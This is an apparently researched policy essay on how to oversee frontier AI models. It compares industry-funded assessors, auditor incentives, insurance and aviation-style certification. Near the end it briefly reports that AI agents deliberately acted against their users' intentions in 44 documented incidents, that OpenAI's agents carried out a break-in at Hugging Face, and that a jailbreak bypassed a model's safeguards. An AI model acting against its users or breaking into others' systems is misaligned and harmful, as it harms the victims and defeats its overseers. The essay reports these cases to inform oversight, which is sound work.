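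Antitrust law and rewards for informers are therefore both part of the answer. Congress is considering an exemption from antitrust law. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Steptoe summarises, would let companies share information about AI security risks and jointly delay risky models, as long as they gave written notice and had no other purpose. An agreement to hold back safeguards would still be illegal, but rivals would have more opportunities to make one.

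Developers might also try to improve their scores instead of their safety. In April 2025, Meta entered a popular public ranking of chatbots with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, rather than the version it had released. Companies would have much more reason to do this if their rank determined whether people could sue them.

Liccardo's own doubts about testing count against his plan, since officials who can't tell whether a model is safe may struggle to tell which of two models is safer. Comparing models cancels out some errors, such as a test that is too easy for every model, but it can't correct for one developer that has trained its model to pass. CAISI would be more reliable at judging what developers do, such as whether they monitor for misuse and pay outsiders to attack their models. Inspectors can check these practices more easily than they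 can predict a model's behaviour.

### The fight over state law

Liccardo's incentive depends on preemption, one of the most contentious issues in AI legislation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, according to TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* had warned that the moratorium would replace state laws "with nothing" and block lawsuits by people whom AI systems had injured or defrauded.

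Obernolte and Trahan tried a narrower version in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that it would have spared general laws and state rules on models already in use. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, argued that a patchwork of fifty state laws would put America behind China. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, opposed any limit on states' efforts to protect workers, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI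 regulation bill*.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reported that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption by the time they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

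Liccardo's version addresses some of these complaints because developers would have to earn the protection and could lose it. State law would still apply to any developer that fell short. But the plan could treat injured people very unevenly. If a criminal used Cedar's model to destroy a hospital's records, the hospital could sue Cedar, but if the criminal used Birch's model, the hospital might have no claim against Birch under state law, even though it had no say in which model the criminal chose.

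AI companies disagree about this kind of shield. In spring 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill to protect developers from liability for catastrophes, such as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, if they had published safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

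Congress could soften the effect on victims by treating best practice as evidence of reasonable care, much as Liccardo suggested in March, without making it a complete defence. It could also pair the shield with a compensation fund, as it did for childhood vaccines in 1986. It limited lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers and later taxed each dose to pay injured people. Or it could protect developers only from state safety rules, without limiting injury lawsuits.

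That last option would be the fairest to victims, but it might not motivate developers much. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large company can comply with those fairly cheaply. A narrow shield would be worth more if states adopted tougher rules, such as the emergency shutdown power that California's experts recommended in November. But Congress would then be rewarding the safest developers with an exemption from the country's strongest safety rules.

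## Can a body paid by the companies be independent of them?

Taxpayers would pay for Liccardo's referee, because CAISI is a government office. Demis Hassabis would have AI companies provide most of the funding for his. Private money already funds the bodies that oversee brokers, rate bonds and inspect nuclear plants. Their records suggest that whether a company can choose its own assessor and keep the findings to itself matters more than whether the money comes from industry.

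### Hassabis's plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Most of its money would come from industry, so that it could afford to hire leading researchers and run large-scale tests. A model would count as frontier if it passed set thresholds on the body's benchmarks, regardless of how much computing power its training had used.

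At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for hacking ability, biological threats and signs of deception, among other things. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the process had met that standard. Developers would help design the early tests, but he wants the body to write its own secret tests eventually, because a developer that knows a test can train its model to pass it.

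Independent members would hold most of the board seats at Demis Hassabis's proposed watchdog, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped it would be running before the end of the year and had briefed the Trump administration on it. In June, the administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

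The plan won support quickly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a similar proposal, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as supervisor.

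Officials circulated a draft executive order over the summer, but it went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The idea came back in October, when President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the SEC from 2017 to 2020. By early December, the organisation did not yet exist.

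### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit company, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. A firm that loses its membership loses most of its business, so FINRA, like a sports league, has real power to exclude. Congress created that power, and a voluntary AI body would lack it.

Member firms pay FINRA well over $1 billion a year in fees, based on their revenue, staff and trading. A firm can't lower its fees by finding a friendlier examiner, because FINRA sends its own. Firms must hand over records when these examiners ask, and FINRA can suspend or bar people who refuse.

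FINRA has more governors from outside the industry than from within it. The Council on Foreign Relations article on the plan warns that this may not be enough, because the outsiders' interests can shift and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

When FINRA's enforcement staff accuse a firm of breaking the rules, a hearing panel decides the case and can reprimand, fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can remove its governors. Calling this "self-regulation" is slightly misleading, because a government agency can overrule FINRA at almost every stage.

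FINRA's critics still think it is too soft. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors, and its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett said that some large firms find occasional multimillion-dollar fines cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it applied the label to no firm in the first year. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that counted at least 13 firms that deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, and one year is a short trial. But its complaint is consistent with that of Bennett, who saw enforcement from the inside.

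### What Alpine Securities changed

A court case has since limited how quickly FINRA can act. In 2022, a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage, for offences that included charging customers $5,000 a month to keep an account. Alpine appealed. FINRA's staff then accused Alpine of continuing to break the rules and opened a fast-track case that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision.

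Alpine sued, arguing that Congress can't give a private company that much government power. In November 2024, all three judges on a federal appeals panel in Washington agreed that Alpine would probably win on this point. The panel let FINRA continue the fast-track case but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out. Two of the judges stressed that the ruling was narrow, and they did not find FINRA as a whole unconstitutional. The third would have halted the fast-track case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

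This problem would be worse for an AI body, because its most valuable power might be to stop a dangerous model within hours. If other courts follow the Alpine ruling, a private body could test the model and recommend a halt, but a government official would have to approve the order before it took effect. That is workable if the official is on call and has the legal authority to act. Congress would probably have to pass a law granting that authority, since the SEC's authority covers securities firms.

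### Verifiers that compete for business

FINRA has no competitors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, prefers "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

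Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has argued for a similar system, which he likens to bank supervision. Developers would join voluntarily and gain protection from some lawsuits in return. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the reasoning behind both proposals, which is that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and can update their standards faster than legislators can amend a law. A nonprofit named Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation based on independent verification organisations.

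Under this system, developers would usually choose and pay their verifier, so a lenient one might win more customers. The government is supposed to prevent this by watching outcomes, but catastrophes are rare. A careless verifier could go years without one, and its record would look the same as a careful verifier's.

States have begun to legislate on private assessors, and their bills differ a good deal.

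- California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would shield a developer from injury lawsuits if it met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Accounts of the bill's fate conflict. LawAI reports that it failed in the latest session, but reports in September had Newsom signing it.
- California's AB 1405 deals with the auditors themselves. In the version that legislators considered in 2025, an auditor would have to enrol with a state agency before doing any AI audit required by state law, and anyone could report its misconduct to that agency. California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A public register helps to expose bad auditors, though it doesn't by itself stop a developer from picking the most lenient name on the list.
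- Illinois's SB 315 makes safety audits compulsory, which sets it apart from state laws that rely on transparency alone.
- Connecticut's new AI law sets up a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers.

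### The White House Accord

Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its own board to oversee all three.

The auditor reports to that board committee. None of the four layers sends its findings to the government or the public. The committee may well take them seriously, but directors answer to shareholders, who could lose a lot of money if the company delayed a popular model. California's experts, by contrast, want assessors to give state regulators their unredacted findings.

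The Accord also lets the companies choose their auditors and testing methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

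The Accord now has at least some deadlines. Besides the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that the six companies would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why payment matters

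A hypothetical auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If it fails the developer's model, it may lose $10 million in fees. If it passes a model it should have failed, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $50 million, which is an expected loss of $2.5 million. Correctly failing the model would therefore cost the auditor more than wrongly passing it.

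This could change in two ways. A public body could assign the auditor, so that failing the model no longer puts the $10 million at risk. Or someone could regularly repeat the auditor's tests. If that raises the chance of exposure to 30%, a false pass costs the auditor $15 million on average, which is more than the $10 million at risk, so the auditor is better off reporting honestly even if the developer hires it.

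Economists tested both changes together in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to divide 473 factories at random into two groups. One group went on hiring its own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

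Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

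This is the best evidence available on how to pay an auditor, because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new rules. But they changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random and how much from the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions a second time, whereas two competent teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is.

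### Bond ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, this arrangement is the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, and the gap makes it possible to see how the source of payment affected ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after it began charging borrowers. The increase came in bonds where S&P had the most to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

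The consequences were much worse before the 2008 financial crisis. A few banks brought the agencies large numbers of complicated mortgage securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's view could take its business to another. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Payment was only part of the cause. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

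In 2010, the Senate voted 64–35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. Congress then weakened the measure by requiring a study first, and the SEC never set up the board. Companies that profit from choosing their own assessors would probably resist a similar rule for AI.

### Nuclear operators policing one another

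People who defend industry self-policing often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and pay for it through dues. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants inspect each plant about every two years and score it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the scores confidential but reads them out at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer also uses them when setting premiums.

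American reactors now run about 90% of the time, up from less than 60% in 1980, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. INPO probably contributed, but public regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

INPO also needed the government's help. It privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh report, and the company's top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because every plant owner knew that one more serious accident could close the whole industry.

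AI companies share some of this fear. After the Hugging Face break-in, politicians demanded new rules for every frontier developer, not only OpenAI. But the electricity companies mostly had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another run safer plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company that slows down to fix a problem may lose them to a rival.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who gets the findings |
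|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | All member firms | FINRA | FINRA, under SEC supervision |
| Bond ratings | The borrower | The borrower | Investors |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | State regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Central fund | Random assignment | State regulator |
| INPO | All nuclear operators | INPO | The plant's owner; other chief executives hear the score |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer and federal overseers |
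| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |

### Objections and replies

Some critics reject the whole approach. Kahn reports that Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told the trade publication *CIO* that self-regulation would inevitably create conflicts of interest. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms companies, wants AI companies to make their decisions in the public interest. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme. But he wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards, and a precise timetable for making the scheme compulsory. Hassabis's plan has no such timetable.

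Supporters reply that a government agency has its own problems. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. A private body can also pay more than the civil service, which helps it hire experts when most of them work for the companies it oversees. These are good reasons to keep assessors outside government, but they don't explain why a developer should be able to choose its own assessor.

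### Insurance instead of auditors

LawAI would change the incentive by making developers buy liability insurance. An auditor that wrongly passes a model has already been paid, whereas an insurer that underestimates the danger must pay the victims out of its own capital. Developers could still shop around for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that won their business by ignoring risks would lose money when claims came in.

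This has worked for other machines. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, because preventing explosions cost it less than paying claims for them.

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the boiler explosions they once learned from. In 2025, several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests they did not trust their own estimates. An insurer is also liable for losses only up to the policy's limit. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and its model could do $100 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $99 billion.

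The nuclear industry has partly dealt with this problem. Each American reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, as INPO's members do. Insurance seems most useful for common and moderate harms, such as a hospital's losses in a cyberattack. For the largest risks, somebody still has to inspect the model before anything goes wrong.

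### Which rules the evidence favours

AI companies can pay for oversight without controlling it, as long as the law sets what each one owes and none can withhold the money after an unwelcome finding. A compulsory levy based on revenue or spending on computing power would meet both conditions, much as FINRA's fees do.

A public body should then assign the assessors and pay them a set fee that covers thorough work. The strongest evidence for this comes from Gujarat, and the history of bond ratings also supports it. Fully random assignment may be impractical at first because few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them will have worked for the developer before. The public body could still rotate assessors and exclude any with a recent financial tie to the developer. It should also pay a second team to repeat some of the tests on the same copy of the model. Assessors should send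 their findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress them.

The people who write the standards need more protection from industry influence than the people who apply them, since a weak standard would make even an honest assessment worthless. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes using only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and having companies pay for shared testing tools. This seems sensible, and fairly cheap for taxpayers, because writing a standard costs much less than running large tests.

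Congress could do all of this and still keep the private assessors in its current bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce Department could assign each developer a licensed verifier and charge the developer for the verifier's work.

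## Would aviation-style certification suit AI models?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's preferred model, also depends on the industry it regulates. The public agency can ground any American aircraft, but it lacks the staff to check every part of a new design, so manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. American airlines still have one of the best safety records of any form of transport. Certification is only one reason for that record, and it may be the hardest to copy for AI.

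### How aviation oversight works

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner first applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The two agree on which rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for any feature the existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer then has to show that the design complies, using calculations, ground tests and flight tests. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012 and did not receive it until 2017, even though the aircraft was a revision of a design the FAA had first approved in 1967.

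Under the rules, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Nobody can fly a test aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (100,000 × 100,000). But if ice can block both sensors at once, they are not independent, and the real risk is much higher.

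A type certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires showing that its factory can reliably build copies of that design. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

The FAA keeps monitoring aircraft after they enter service. When it finds a dangerous fault, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that describes the fault and what owners must inspect or repair, and by when. If waiting would be too dangerous, the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type. In January 2024, it grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew out of one in flight.

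Pilots, controllers and mechanics also report mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a national reporting scheme and handed it to NASA in 1976, because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty.

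A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and can subpoena evidence. The manufacturer and the airline lend it experts, since they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB leads the investigation, excludes their lawyers and writes the conclusions itself. It can't punish anyone or change a rule, but it publishes the probable cause and recommends improvements. The Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. Congress made the board fully independent of that department in 1974, partly because the FAA's own mistakes can contribute to a crash.

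### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

Large manufacturers run in-house units whose staff decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of a design meet the agency's rules. Boeing has had one since 2009. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit by late 2016.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing decided an unwanted activation in normal flight would not be catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for reviewing it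 did not learn of the change.

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa the following March, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false sensor reading made the plane's MCAS flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. China and many other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

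A House committee later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

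Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not end delegation. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a fine. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can take control of a critical function without a pilot's command. The FAA must also examine new safety-critical features, and the assumptions about how pilots will react to them, before it lets a manufacturer's staff approve those features.

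The 2020 reforms dealt mostly with design, but the 2024 panel blowout resulted from a factory error. Boeing's workers had not put back four bolts, and the NTSB faulted both Boeing's control of its factory and the FAA's supervision of it.

An AI regulator could repeat the MAX mistake if it relied on private assessors before it had enough experts of its own to notice what they missed. To avoid this, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that the government do the checking first. The government would hand the work to approved private assessors only gradually, as a healthy market develops, and would always keep the power to act when they fail.

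### What Amodei and Anthropic proposed in June

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. He wrote that if a model did not meet high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed".

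Anthropic's accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained such a model would have to comply if it had no revenue but a $1.2 billion annual research budget, while a university that trained an equally powerful model on a small budget would not. Anthropic expects that a capability test may need to supplement the compute threshold as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

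Developers would have to assess their models for Amodei's four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish its own opinion of the risk, and could criticise the developer freely as long as it protected trade secrets.

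Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, and perhaps assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. A trial in Gujarat, India, assigned pollution auditors to industrial plants at random.

The framework is less definite about who could stop a model. Anthropic wants some way "to block or deter" dangerous releases but presents the details as options for legislators. A government agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. It could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases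 restrict a model already in use.

Legislators could also limit these powers by making the agency go to court, with temporary orders for emergencies, and by barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would prevent the agency from acting even if government scientists concluded that a model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, as long as a qualified evaluator with good access disagreed and the developer had published everything required.

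The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but Anthropic's framework does not require developers to wait for a certificate before releasing a model. The government's power would therefore be more like an airworthiness directive than a type certificate. Amodei is cautious because he thinks regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and he wants protection against political favouritism. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

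Amodei also wrote that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI systems became more like nuclear materials than aircraft. His November principles were already stricter.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan in which the government would do more of the testing but have less power over releases. CAISI would test the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and equipment. It would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

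Khan (2026) gave the most detailed criticism in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan argued that an evaluator who can't withhold permission is not really a gatekeeper. Disclosure and lawsuits might be enough to discipline developers in most cases, but neither would undo a catastrophe. But she saw some value in the design because it keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and the public.

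She also objected that the deadline would weaken the rule most when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI had 30 days per model and staff to test only two at a time, and four developers submitted models in the same week, two could go on sale untested. Khan suggested a short extension when CAISI runs late. She thought government assessors might be quicker to set up than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers.

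| | FAA | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The manufacturer; FAA engineers and company staff acting for the FAA check the results | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer and CAISI, plus outside audits |
| Before release | The FAA must approve the design | No approval needed | CAISI tests the model, but cannot block it |
| After release | The FAA can order repairs or ground the type | An agency could restrict the model in extreme cases, perhaps only through a court | CAISI has no power to withdraw the model |
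| Incident reports | Airlines report accidents to the NTSB; staff can report mistakes to NASA in confidence | To a government agency within 15 days | Required for deployed models, with no set deadline |

The plans also differ on state law. OpenAI would have Congress override state laws on the same risks once the federal system was in place. Anthropic would keep them unless the federal law was at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework. Khan worried that under OpenAI's plan Congress might override state laws years before CAISI was ready to replace them.

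OpenAI may have changed its position since June. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that stronger federal testing could prevent harm, so that safety doesn't rely mainly on accountability afterwards. In September, the company asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such gates would be useful only if someone could block a model's release, a power that OpenAI's June plan denied CAISI.

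### Why design approval fits AI badly

Aircraft engineers can calculate the chance of a disaster because they know how metal cracks and how often sensors fail. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model. They can add several safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running a separate filter on its answers. But they can't multiply the safeguards' failure rates together, as engineers can with independent sensors, because one cleverly worded request might get past both.

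Testing the whole model doesn't solve the problem either. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure. Those tests would also have to resemble real use, but attackers look for unusual requests that testers didn't think of.

An airliner also has a defined job, and trained crews keep it within the limits its manual sets on weight, speed and altitude. A general-purpose model might help with homework or run a company's software, and its users can connect it to tools that did not exist when the evaluator tested it. Anthropic's four risk areas make evaluation more manageable, since an evaluator need not approve every use. But even the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, depends on what the amateur already knows and what other resources he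 has.

A third objection is that certification is slow. The 737 MAX took five years to certify, whereas the leading AI model has changed every few weeks in 2026. Even a six-month review could leave a developer selling a model that several competitors had overtaken. This objection is weaker than the first two, because the pace of competition is partly a choice and Congress could slow every developer equally. But a slow review would also delay safety improvements.

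Updates would be difficult to handle too. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. Boeing's MCAS flight-control software shows the risk of misjudging this, because a revision that looked minor on paper changed how the aircraft behaved. An AI developer can make a model considerably more capable without retraining it, by giving it more time to reason or better tools.

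Amodei gave another reason to avoid detailed approval rules. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he thought a rigid list of requirements could easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks.

The production certificate may suit AI better than the type certificate. It approves a manufacturer's system for building aircraft, and an AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's system for containing and monitoring its models. Inspectors could check whether a test network is cut off from the internet or how quickly staff respond to an alarm, which is much easier than predicting everything a model might do.

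### Recalls and incident reports

Recalling a model is in some ways easier than recalling an aircraft. Airlines may need months to repair a fleet, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer within hours. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run them. The developer can't take back the copies and, as Khan pointed out, can't see what goes wrong with them.

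The government has already tried something like grounding an aircraft. Its June order against Anthropic effectively forced the company to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Officials cited a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments."

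The order shows that officials can take a model out of use quickly. But a good airworthiness directive also specifies what the manufacturer must fix, and here the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. They started developing one while the models were offline. A regulator that wants to ground models needs to settle beforehand how it will judge such problems and when it will let a model return.

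Incident reporting looks easier to transfer to AI, and it has wide support. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give them seven days and require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. But deciding which incidents must be reported is difficult. Khan noted that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

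AI also needs something like NASA's scheme for reporting mistakes that did no harm. METR came close in May 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It can't fine anyone, which probably makes companies more willing to share bad news. But the companies took part voluntarily and could decline next time. A public scheme could also take confidential reports directly from engineers, who may know about a problem before their managers want to discuss it.

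### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in?

The July break-in at Hugging Face led to the closest thing AI has had to a plane crash investigation. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI disclosed this the next day.

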